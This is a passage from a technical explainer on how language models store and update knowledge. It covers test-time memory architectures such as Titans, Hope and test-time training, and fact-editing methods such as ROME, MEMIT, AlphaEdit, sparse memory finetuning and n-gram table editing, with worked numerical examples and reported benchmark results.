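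Now store the value (0, 0) under a second key, *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first. Reading *k*₂ currently returns (0.9, 0.45), so the update is

*M*′ = *M* − 0.5 × (0.9, 0.45)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8)

The new rows are (1.23, −0.36) and (0.615, −0.18). Reading *k*₂ returns (0.45, 0.225), which is closer to zero, as intended. But reading the first key now returns (1.23, 0.615) instead of (1.5, 0.75), an unintended change.

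Writing under *k*₂ shifts the reading at *k* by η(*k*₂·*k*)(*v*₂ − *Mk*₂). This shift, called interference, is zero only if the keys are at right angles or the new value is already in place. In *d* dimensions, at most *d* keys can all be at right angles to one another, so a matrix memory with more keys than that cannot keep them all separate.

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Memoir*, tested how extra writing affects recall when keys overlap. Their network has only 81,738 parameters and goes over its input several times before answering. One version wrote to its memory on every pass, while another only read from it until the passes were over. After 240 training steps, the first recalled 52.0% of values correctly and the second 65.6%. After 960 steps, both recalled every value, so writing on every pass slowed learning on this task but did not limit what the network could eventually do. The first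 version made about seven times as many writes, so either the number of writes or their timing could explain the result.

### Titans and ATLAS

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, 2025) replaced the matrix with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a stack of matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them, and ordinary transformers have one after each attention layer. An MLP with two or more layers can store non-linear relations between keys and values, which a single matrix cannot.

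The memory *M* learns by reducing ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*<sub>t</sub>) − *v*<sub>t</sub>‖² as each token *x*<sub>t</sub> arrives. The full update has two lines:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub>*S*<sub>t−1</sub> − η<sub>t</sub>∇ℓ(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>; *x*<sub>t</sub>)

*M*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)*M*<sub>t−1</sub> + *S*<sub>t</sub>

The researchers call the gradient ∇ℓ "surprise" because it is large when the memory's output for the new token is far from its target. If the memory is a matrix and μ<sub>t</sub> and α<sub>t</sub> are zero, the two lines reduce to the delta rule, apart from a factor of two in the step size.

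The term μ<sub>t</sub>*S*<sub>t−1</sub> is momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. The gradient can shrink after a few surprising tokens, and without momentum the memory may then miss the important text that follows. When the subject changes, the model can set μ<sub>t</sub> near zero to drop the earlier surprise. The forgetting gate α<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the whole memory is erased, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. Layers trained in the outer loop compute μ<sub>t</sub>, η<sub>t</sub> and α<sub>t</sub> separately for each token.

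Each of these parts contributes to the results. On a long-context test, the memory without any attention layers scored 92.7%. Its score fell to 87.1% without momentum, 85.6% without the forgetting gate and 85.3% with a matrix in place of the MLP.

Updating the memory after every token would leave most of a GPU idle. The software therefore cuts the text into chunks and computes the gradients for a whole chunk from the memory's state at its start. A memory built this way lags slightly behind the text, so designers usually pair it with attention over the most recent tokens. Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of attaching the memory:

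- **Memory as a context.** The model splits the text into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory, then puts what it retrieves in front of the segment for attention to read. The output of attention in turn updates the memory.
- **Memory as a gate.** Attention over a sliding window of recent tokens runs alongside the memory, and a gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as a layer.** The text passes through the memory first and then through sliding-window attention.

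All three also have a few trained vectors that hold general knowledge about the task and stay fixed during use.

The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Memory as a context and memory as a gate both averaged 52.5% on a set of mostly common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. Memory as a layer, the arrangement most earlier hybrids used, averaged 50.9%. In tests of finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler, memory as a context scored between 95.2% and 98.4%, depending on the item.

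Titans also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through very long documents. However, the researchers had fine-tuned Titans but not GPT-4 for the benchmark, so the comparison is less informative than it seems.

ATLAS, a 2025 successor from an overlapping group at Google, changes what each step learns from. In Titans the new gradient comes from the current token, and momentum preserves only a fading trace of earlier ones. ATLAS keeps the last *c* keys and values and learns from all of them again at each step. Behrouz and colleagues restate its update, the Omega rule, in the *Nested Learning* paper. With the gradient written out, it is

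*M*<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>*M*<sub>t−1</sub> − Σ<sub>i=t−c+1…t</sub> γ<sub>t,i</sub>∇ℓ(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>; *k*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>)

where γ<sub>t,i</sub> says how much each token in the window counts. Here α<sub>t</sub> is the share of the memory to keep, not the share to erase.

The earlier example shows why a window helps. If the memory starts as it was before the write under *k*₂ and the next step learns from both pairs, with a step size of 0.5 and no forgetting, reading the first key returns (1.48, 0.74), almost unchanged from (1.5, 0.75). But the memory learns the second pair more slowly, and reading its key returns (0.6, 0.3) instead of (0.45, 0.225). A larger window protects more of the recent text, but the model has to store the keys and values in that window and do more computation per step.

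### Nested Learning and Hope

Titans has one part that changes at every chunk and another that never changes after release. Behrouz and colleagues treat these as two points on a scale of update frequencies. In an ordinary transformer, they assign the MLPs a frequency of zero and attention an infinite frequency, because attention recomputes its output from the stored keys and values. Nested Learning adds parts that update at intermediate rates.

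Their continuum memory system replaces a transformer's single MLP with a chain of them. The MLP at level ℓ has weights θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup> and updates once every *C*<sub>ℓ</sub> tokens. When the token count *i* is a multiple of *C*<sub>ℓ</sub>,

θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup><sub>i+1</sub> = θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup><sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>t=i−C<sub>ℓ</sub>…i</sub> η<sub>t</sub>∇L(θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup><sub>t</sub>; *x*<sub>t</sub>)

and at every other token θ<sup>(ℓ)</sup> stays as it is. L is the loss for the task, which for a language model is next-token prediction. Over 8,192 tokens, an MLP with *C* = 512 takes 16 steps and one with *C* = 2,048 takes four.

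The researchers hope that slower levels will still hold knowledge that a faster level has overwritten. In some versions, the outer loop also trains the levels' starting states together, so that knowledge can return to the faster level. The researchers say this does not solve catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new material.

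Hope, the complete model, puts a modified Titans memory in front of the continuum memory system. In ordinary Titans, the layers that produce keys, values, step sizes and forgetting rates stay fixed after training, but in Hope they are small memories too and change as the model reads. Each one also generates the target values for its own updates. Only the layer that produces queries stays fixed. A variant called Hope-Attention replaces the modified Titans memory with ordinary attention.

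The researchers trained Hope at 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion. The average scores on a set of reasoning and language tests were:

| Model | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

The transformer did better on tests of exact recall than Hope or Titans without attention. When models had to find a long random identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 40.8%, Hope 24.8%, and Titans without attention 21.2%. When they had to retrieve a particular item from a text containing several similar ones, the transformer scored 61.4%, Hope 14.8%, and Titans without attention 8.2%. Hope-Attention's scores were close to the transformer's on both tests, at 42.4% and 60.8%, which suggests that precise retrieval depends mostly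 on attention.

The experiments closest to continual learning started from released Llama 3 models. The researchers set the existing MLPs to update at different frequencies and continued pre-training on 15 billion tokens. The adapted model then learned Kalamang and Manchu, two languages with very few speakers, one after the other, and translated from both. An ordinary model with the same extra pre-training lost most of what it had gained from the texts. Hope with three extra memory levels did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

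### Test-time training in existing layers

Titans and Hope add new kinds of memory to a network. Another approach uses the MLPs a transformer already has, and trains them on the text in much the same way as pre-training did. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, the model takes one gradient step on its next-token loss:

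*W*<sub>i</sub> = *W*<sub>i−1</sub> − η(1/*b*) Σ<sub>t in batch i</sub> ∇ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*W*<sub>i−1</sub>)

where *b* is the number of tokens in the batch and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the loss on token *t*. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore triggers about 128 steps. *W* covers only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that never changes during use, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The attention layers stay frozen because changing them made training unstable.

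An older technique, dynamic evaluation, also trains an ordinary model on the text it is reading. Tandon and colleagues add the outer loop, which searches for starting weights *W*<sub>0</sub> that give a low loss after the inner steps have begun. In a toy model without attention, training on the text barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary pre-training, but with starting weights from the outer loop, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

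The model keeps learning while it writes. Once its output fills a batch, it takes a gradient step on that output and continues with the new weights. Its answers can therefore change its weights, just as a user's document can.

The largest models in the study had three billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, the method predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer with full attention. It ran 2.7 times faster than that transformer at 128,000 tokens and, according to NVIDIA, 35 times faster at two million. Training takes more computation because the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients, and at a length of 8,000 tokens it ran 3.4 times slower than ordinary pre-training.

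Better prediction did not bring better recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in filler text and asked the model to repeat it:

| Length of text | Share within the 8K window | Sliding window alone | End-to-End Test-Time Training | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32K | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64K | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
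| 128K | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

The method's score follows the second column closely. The model found the key about as often as the key fell inside the attention window, so the updated weights seem to have contributed nothing to recalling it. This is consistent with the prediction results, because knowing a book's style, subject and characters helps to predict its next word, and a model can store these without storing any particular string of digits. Most of the gain over full attention also came from tokens early in the text, so the gain can't come mainly from remembering distant passages.

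*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) makes a smaller change to the network. A modern MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the results into an intermediate vector, and multiplies that by a third matrix, *W*<sub>down</sub>. The method freezes the first two matrices and updates only the third. Nearly every current language model already has *W*<sub>down</sub>, so the method doesn't require a new kind of layer.

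*Select-TTT* (2026), which builds on this method, spells out the update. For each chunk of text, the rows of *Z* are the intermediate vectors, which serve as keys, and the rows of *V̂* are the values the memory should return. The loss is −⟨*ZW*<sub>down</sub>, *V̂*⟩, which falls as the outputs line up with the values. One gradient step gives

*W*<sub>down</sub> ← *W*<sub>down</sub> + η*Z*ᵀ*V̂*

This update has the same form as the linear-attention update. Unlike the delta rule, it does not subtract what the matrix already returns, so repeated text keeps adding to the same entries. Without that subtraction, the hardware can process a large chunk in one multiplication. The method needs a useful *V̂*. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* reports that designs of this kind often use a small extra network to build it from the activations of neighbouring tokens, and proposes a different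 training target for the same updates.

### Retrofitting, scale and recall

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed cartridges, objected that architectures with this kind of memory require training from scratch, had not been shown to work in large models, and recall details less well than attention does.

Later work has largely answered the first objection. The Llama experiments in *Nested Learning* started from released weights, as did Chen and colleagues, who attached a delta-rule memory to a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama. *In-Place Test-Time Training* is designed for existing MLPs. But retrofitting still takes training, and 15 billion tokens of further pre-training is far more than a cartridge needs. NVIDIA also suggests starting End-to-End Test-Time Training from an ordinary pre-trained transformer, but as a way to reduce training overhead in future.

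The objection about scale is weaker than it was. Titans tested models of up to 760 million parameters, while the later studies trained models of 1.3 billion and 3 billion from scratch and adapted one of 8 billion. Tandon and colleagues found that their method's advantage over full attention shrank as model size increased, then roughly levelled off from about 760 million parameters. They expect the advantage to hold in large production models. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the largest current models have hundreds of times more parameters than any they trained.

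The criticism about recall holds for models that rely on the memory alone. The strong Titans results are harder to interpret. Tandon and colleagues tested a broadly similar memory, which found the pass-key in 43% of 16,000-token texts, whereas the Titans paper reports 96.2% for its memory without attention. The models differed in memory design and training data, so both results could be right, but a high score in one set-up does not carry over to another. Adding full attention restores recall, as Hope-Attention shows, but the computation per token then grows with the length of the text, which these memories were meant to avoid.

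No direct comparison settles whether this approach is better than cartridges. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that cartridges sometimes do better than putting the text in the prompt, but left them out of their experiments because Hope uses more memory and the two methods require such different resources. The better choice may depend mostly on the task. A memory that updates during reading can handle a conversation or a stream of text that isn't available in advance, when there is no time to train a cartridge.

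### What happens when the session ends

All of these systems can discard their weight changes after a session, and most are described as if they do. Tandon and colleagues, for example, chose long training documents partly to avoid resetting the MLPs between short ones. To let the model continue where it left off, an operator would have to save different things for each system.

| System | What changes during use | At the end of a session | What an operator would have to save |
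|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | The memory MLP | Returns to its trained starting state | The MLP's weights, the running surprise *S* and the recent attention window |
| ATLAS | The memory | Returns to its starting state | The memory's weights and the window of keys and values |
| Hope | The Titans-style memories and the chain of MLPs | Depends on the version: some reset each level when its context ends | All of these weights, and any gradients waiting for a slow level's next update |
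| End-to-End Test-Time Training | One MLP in each of the last quarter of blocks | Returns to *W*<sub>0</sub> | Those MLPs, the attention window and any tokens in an unfinished batch |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | *W*<sub>down</sub> in the chosen MLPs | Returns to the trained matrix | The changed matrices, or their difference from the originals, and the KV cache |

The server needs a separate copy of the changing weights for each active user, because otherwise one person's text would affect another's answers. These copies are a manageable size. In the 760-million-parameter version of End-to-End Test-Time Training, the MLPs that change contain 88 million weights, which take up 176 megabytes at 16 bits each, not counting the attention window. A saved copy would probably be useless with a later version of the model, because the new model's retrained layers would produce different keys.

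Hope's slow levels come closest, by design, to lasting memory. An operator could let them keep updating from one session to the next, so that what they learned would persist. *Nested Learning* tests learning only within one stream of text or across a sequence of tasks, so its results do not show how such a model would behave after months of serving different people.

Jaber and Jaber propose a more deliberate transfer in a design that gives each user two fast memories and all users one shared set of slow weights. During a "sleep" phase, the system would move information from the fast memories into the shared weights and then reset the fast memories. They did not test this step. The transfer would turn a private, session-bound update into a persistent one for everybody, and the shared weights would no longer match the evaluated checkpoint.

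## How are new facts written permanently into a released model?

Suppose a released model learned in training that Brenholt Optics, an invented company, has its headquarters in Ghent, and the company then moves to Porto. A memory that updates as the model reads could store the new location until the conversation ends. To correct the model's answers in later conversations too, the operator has to change weights that persist.

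Fine-tuning the whole model on "Brenholt Optics has its headquarters in Porto" would teach it that fact, but would also change weights that it uses for everything else. The methods below are designed to put the change where it will rarely affect how the model handles other text.

### How researchers measure an edit

A model that repeats the new sentence may still have learned very little. Researchers therefore ask several kinds of question after an edit:

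| What the test measures | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall ("efficacy") | The headquarters of Brenholt Optics are in … | Porto |
| Rephrasings ("generalization") | Where does Brenholt Optics have its head office? | Porto |
| Consequences | In which country does Brenholt Optics have its head office? | Portugal |
| Other facts left alone ("specificity") | Where does another Ghent company have its head office? | Ghent |

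*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, the most widely used test of these edits. It contains 21,919 false statements, so a model cannot pass by already knowing them. Each statement comes with two rephrasings and ten questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still true. An older test, zsRE, checks whether an edit has changed other facts by asking about a random unrelated one. Meng and colleagues found that this detects damage poorly, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

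On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model now gives the new answer, "Porto", a higher probability than the old one, "Ghent", even if it would still answer "Lisbon". zsRE is stricter, since the new answer has to be the model's top choice. Neither tests whether the model can work out what follows from the new fact, so researchers also use MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine an edited fact with others. They also check fluency, since an edited model may start repeating the new word.

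### ROME

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, grew out of an experiment on where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with 1,000 facts it could complete correctly. When they added noise to the tokens that named the subject, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then put back activations from the undisturbed run, a few at a time, to see which restored the answer. Activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. Restoring the output of about ten neighbouring MLPs there recovered 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

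ROME therefore edits the second matrix, *W*, of a middle-layer MLP, which turns an intermediate vector into the layer's output. The method treats *W* as a store of key-value pairs. The vector *k* that enters *W* at the end of "Brenholt Optics" is the key for the company, and the value *Wk* is what this layer contributes about it. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.

The edit needs a key *k*∗ and a new value *v*∗. To get the key, software puts 50 short random texts in front of the company's name and averages the resulting vectors. To get the value, it leaves all the weights alone and takes gradient steps on the MLP's output vector until the model predicts "Porto". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Brenholt Optics is a", so that the company does not turn into something else. The new matrix is then

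*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The first bracket is the correction, as in the delta rule. The row vector (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ determines how much of the correction applies to any other key. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that *W*′*k*∗ equals *v*∗ exactly. The method gets its name from the fact that a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one.

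*C* is *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are the keys of everything already stored in the layer. Nobody has a list of those keys, so the researchers estimate *C* from the keys produced when the model processes Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return *v*∗ for *k*∗, the formula gives the one with the smallest total squared error on the old keys. Without *C*, the formula would be the delta rule with a step large enough to remove the error on *k*∗ at once.

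To see how *C* protects other facts, take some other key *k*. The edit changes its value by the correction multiplied by

(*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

Suppose keys have only two components, and the old keys are mostly large in the first and small in the second, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let *k*∗ = (1, 1). A key (1, 0) then receives 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the correction, and a key (0, 1) receives about 99%. Without *C*, each would receive 50%. Including *C* therefore reduces the side effects on the average old fact but increases them on an unusual one whose key lies mostly along the second component.

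Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL, one at a time. Their method, ROME, scored 100.0% on recalling the new fact and 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. It scored 75.4% on neighbouring facts, which an edit should leave unchanged, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100.0% on recall, but only 40.4% on neighbouring facts.

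ROME edits work in one direction only. After an edit that places Brenholt in Porto, the question "Which optics company has its headquarters in Porto?" may still not produce "Brenholt", and fixing that takes a second edit. An edit's effects on related facts are harder to predict. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which is consistent with the edit but not implied by it. A model edited to place Brenholt in Porto might likewise make up a Portuguese founder for the company.

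### From MEMIT to AlphaEdit

ROME writes a single fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and those of *M*₁ the new values, the change to a matrix *W* is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *R* = *M*₁ − *WK*₁

*R* contains the corrections for all the new facts. *C*₀ serves the same role as ROME's *C*, but is multiplied by a number λ that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. ROME fits its one new fact exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on both old and new facts.

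MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it edits six layers. The earliest supplies a sixth of the change needed, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, and the software recomputes the activations after each layer is edited. After 10,000 zsRE edits, GPT-J recalled 96.7% of the facts and answered 89.7% of the rephrasings. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0% and 19.6%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the whole family of methods.

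An operator is more likely to receive corrections over months than all at once, and MEMIT handles gradual corrections less well. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that performance on neighbouring facts declined continuously as MEMIT wrote one fact after another into GPT-J.

MEMIT weighs damage to old facts against success with new ones. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented in *AlphaEdit*, tries to rule the damage out. It collects the keys *K*₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for directions that none of them uses. A projection matrix *P* removes everything else from the update, so that Δ*PK*₀ = 0 and therefore

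(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

Every sampled fact keeps its old value, however large the edit. In the two-component example, if the old keys used only the first direction, *P* would reduce *k*∗ = (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the key (1, 0) would pick up none of the correction instead of 1%. The full update is

Δ*P* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*<sub>p</sub>*K*<sub>p</sub>ᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

where *K*<sub>p</sub> holds the keys of earlier edits, so that the new ones disturb them less, and the identity matrix *I* keeps the change small.

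Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, in successive batches:

| Llama 3 (8B) | Recall | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| After MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| After AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares two possible answers, so random choice would score about 50%. AlphaEdit scores far higher than MEMIT here, though MEMIT also recalled 98.6% on GPT-J.

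The last column seems inconsistent with a guarantee that old facts stay unchanged. One reason for the discrepancy is that the guarantee is approximate. Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. The guarantee also covers only the sampled facts, and the key for another Ghent company may be more similar to Brenholt's than to any key in the sample. Wu (2026) adds in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* that the constraint protects a layer's output only for fixed keys, and that a change in an earlier layer can move the keys.

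*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the method's main scores and then tested it on newer models. After 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-3B, recall of the edited facts was 99.8%, and the score on neighbouring facts had fallen only from 84.0% to 80.0%. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where recall was 48.9% and 45.3%. The likely causes are small differences in the models' design. For instance, AlphaEdit assumes that an MLP's output is added to the other activations unchanged, but Gemma-2 rescales it first.

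Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text while scoring about 99% on recall. A bug in the original text-generation code caused part of the problem. Fixing it helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not establish whether the edits caused the remaining damage. The CounterFact recall test compares probabilities and doesn't require the model to generate text, so a model can pass it and still be useless. Scores on that test had also collapsed by 5,000 edits. As of 2026, direct editing can change a moderate number of facts in a model whose design suits it, but the operator needs to read the edited model's output.

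### Sparse memory finetuning

ROME and its successors slightly change nearly every number in a matrix, and rely on algebra to keep the changes from affecting other facts. Another approach gives the model so much storage that a new fact can go in a part that few other facts use. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a memory layer.

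Their model has 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. In layer 12, a pool of one million slots replaces the MLP. Each slot has a key and a value, both of which are weights set in pre-training. When a token arrives, the layer computes a query *q*, finds the 32 slots whose keys match it best, and mixes their values:

*y* = Σ<sub>i in the best 32</sub> softmax(*k*<sub>i</sub>·*q*) *v*<sub>i</sub>

It does this four times with different queries. A small calculation then scales the result according to the token. The researchers count about 33,000 parameters used per token in this layer, compared with 50 million in the MLP it replaced.

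To teach the model about Brenholt's move, the operator would write a batch of paraphrases of the new sentence and run the model on them. The paraphrases might read many thousands of slots. Most of those slots also serve other purposes, such as grammar or general facts about companies, and training them all causes forgetting. The method therefore scores each slot *i* with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

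score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*(*j*)] × log[(|*B*| + 1) / (|*B*<sub>i</sub>| + 1)]

Here *c*(*i*) counts how often the batch reads slot *i*, *B* is a set of 1,000 batches of general web text, and *B*<sub>i</sub> is the subset that read slot *i*.

Suppose the model reads slots 100,000 times in total while processing the paraphrases. It reads one slot 200 times, but 900 of the 1,000 background batches also use that slot at least once, so its score is 0.002 × log(1001/901), or 0.0002. It reads another slot only 50 times, but just four background batches use it, so its score is 0.0005 × log(1001/5), or 0.0026, about thirteen times the first slot's score. The method then takes a gradient step on the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, 0.05% of the pool, and freezes everything else. Anyone who uses this copy of the model gets the change.

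Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA, one at a time, using a batch of 64 paraphrases for each. They measured forgetting by the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. When the methods had learned the new facts equally well, the score had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning.

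Part of this gap comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Sparse memory used plain gradient descent and the other methods used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser, because those choices suited them best. With plain gradient descent, one LoRA setting lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it also learned less, scoring 0.58 on TriviaQA while sparse memory scored above 0.7. When all the methods used AdamW, sparse memory still forgot the least.

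The researchers also checked whether a fact occupies few slots. They counted the slots that the model read for every paraphrase of a fact and for the matching quiz question, and typically found 100 to 500. Training fewer than that was often enough for the model to answer correctly. For a question about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, 169 slots were common to all the wordings, and training 25 was enough.

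NaturalQuestions is a broad test, much like the specificity questions in zsRE. A drop of 11% is a good sign for the model's general knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether the model now also places other Ghent companies in Porto. The experiments also did not test whether the model gets the consequences of a new fact right.

The method also needs a memory layer, which most released models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after pre-training and again finds little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's mathematical reasoning.

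### Tables that the model looks up by token

A few recent models have a memory for which it is easier to predict which weights a text will use. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a large table of learned vectors, called an n-gram table because the last two or three tokens (an n-gram) alone determine which rows the model reads. At each position, the model reads 16 rows of 160 numbers each and feeds them into its second layer.

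For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. At the end of "the headquarters of Brenholt Optics", the model reads the rows for "Brenholt Optics" and "of Brenholt Optics". In "Where does Brenholt Optics have its head office?", it reads the rows for "Brenholt Optics" and "does Brenholt Optics". An edit that relies on the three-word rows from the first wording will not work for the second. The rows for "Brenholt Optics" work for both, and the model will hardly ever read them in text about other companies.

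Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, adapt direct editing to such a table. The model first writes several versions of the statement, with varied words just before the company's name. As in ROME, gradient steps then find a change to the vector at the end of the name that makes the model predict "Porto". The last step divides this change among the rows, by minimising

‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub>‖*u*<sub>j</sub>‖²

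*A* records which rows each wording reads, *B* holds the changes wanted for each wording, and *U* holds the changes *u*<sub>j</sub> to the rows. The penalty λ<sub>j</sub> is larger for short or common n-grams. If a wording reads one rare row with λ = 0.1 and one common row with λ = 1, the rare row supplies 83% of the wanted change, the common row supplies 8%, and the rest of the change is not made. The penalty serves the same purpose as *C* in ROME.

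On CounterFact, EngramEdit scored 99.5% on recall and 97.0% on rephrasings, while the score on neighbouring facts fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%. Fine-tuning the table at the subject's position protected neighbouring facts equally well but scored only 59.1% on rephrasings, which suggests that the location of the edit protects other facts and the varied wordings help it generalise. Cai and colleagues also used MQuAKE to test whether models could infer the consequences of an edit, such as getting from Porto to Portugal. When the models reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method.

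EngramEdit changes the table for everyone, and somebody has to state the fact and run the optimisation. *Delta N-gram* does without both. Its writer network fills a patch for each user while the table stays frozen. Every position in the user's text produces a write to each row it reads, and for write *a* the network computes a target value *v*<sub>a</sub> and a strength β<sub>a</sub> in a forward pass. If a block of text produces *n* writes to row *j*, the patch Δ<sub>j</sub> becomes

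Δ<sub>j</sub> ← (1 − *w*<sub>j</sub>)Δ<sub>j</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>a</sub> β<sub>a</sub>*v*<sub>a</sub>, where *w*<sub>j</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>a</sub> β<sub>a</sub>

This is the delta rule with a separate key for every row. Suppose a row holds a single number, initially 0, and gets two writes with targets 4 and 2 and strengths 0.5 and 0.25. Then *w*, the average strength, is 0.375, and the row becomes 1.25. Repeating the block would raise it to about 2.03, and further repeats would bring it towards 3.33, which lies between the two targets. Averaging keeps the value bounded. If the rule added the strengths instead, a block of twenty writes of strength 0.25 would multiply the old value by −4, and repeated blocks would make the row grow rapidly without limit.

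A conversation of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens produces a patch of 78 to 145 megabytes. A user could keep the patch on their own device, send it with each request and clear it at any time.

In a very small test, a prototype with 0.6 billion parameters retained earlier facts strikingly well. Its writer had been trained on question-answering. The prototype read one fact about each of 16 invented worlds, then a second fact about each. After the second write, it still answered all 16 questions about the first facts and 15 of 16 about the new ones. Updating the same table with gradient steps preserved only two to four of the first facts.

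However, when the questions were worded differently, the prototype got two of 16 right, the same as with an empty memory. It also followed a revised value in only five of 16 worlds, so a user who first told it "Ghent" and later corrected this to "Porto" would probably not see the correction take effect.

The writer in the full-scale version, on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was trained on ordinary text instead, and it helps the model continue a text. With an earlier news report in memory, the model's loss on a later report about the same event fell by 0.068 per token, from 1.84. About two-thirds of that reduction also appeared when the memory held a report on a different event.

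In a test called LoCoMo, writing ten long conversations into memory did not help the model answer questions. It replied "No information available" to all 1,540 questions and scored 0.44 out of 100, compared with 56.8 when the conversation was in its prompt.

The paper suggests that when the model begins an answer, it reads from rows where the fact was not stored. Its experiments support this explanation but do not prove it. The sentence about Porto writes to the rows for "headquarters in", which helps when a later text reaches those words. A chatbot's answer begins right after the formatting tokens that open its turn, and none of the ten conversations had written to the rows for those tokens. Attention could still carry information forward from "Brenholt Optics" in the question, but the writer never trained on a task that rewarded storing it in the rows for that name.

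The table can hold answers. Wu, who also wrote *Delta N-gram*, had earlier trained the same table by gradient steps on seven tasks about word forms, and the model then answered 255 of 448 test items correctly, compared with 125 with the forward-only writer. The gradient training changed the model's internal activations on general mathematics text by 26%, while LoRA changed them by 64% to 97%. The table therefore seems to be a good place for new facts, and the weak part of *Delta N-gram* seems to be the network that writes to it.

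## Do repeated permanent updates accumulate or overwrite each other?

An operator who edits a model this week to say that Brenholt Optics is in Porto will have other facts to correct next week. If the model is to keep learning in service, its thousandth update must leave the first 999 intact. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both got worse as edits accumulated.

### Shared weights and catastrophic forgetting

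A neural network has no separate place for each fact. The same weights help to predict text about companies, metals and grammar, so a training step that improves one prediction also changes others. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on old material, and Δθ the change that new training makes to the weights. The loss on the old material then changes by roughly

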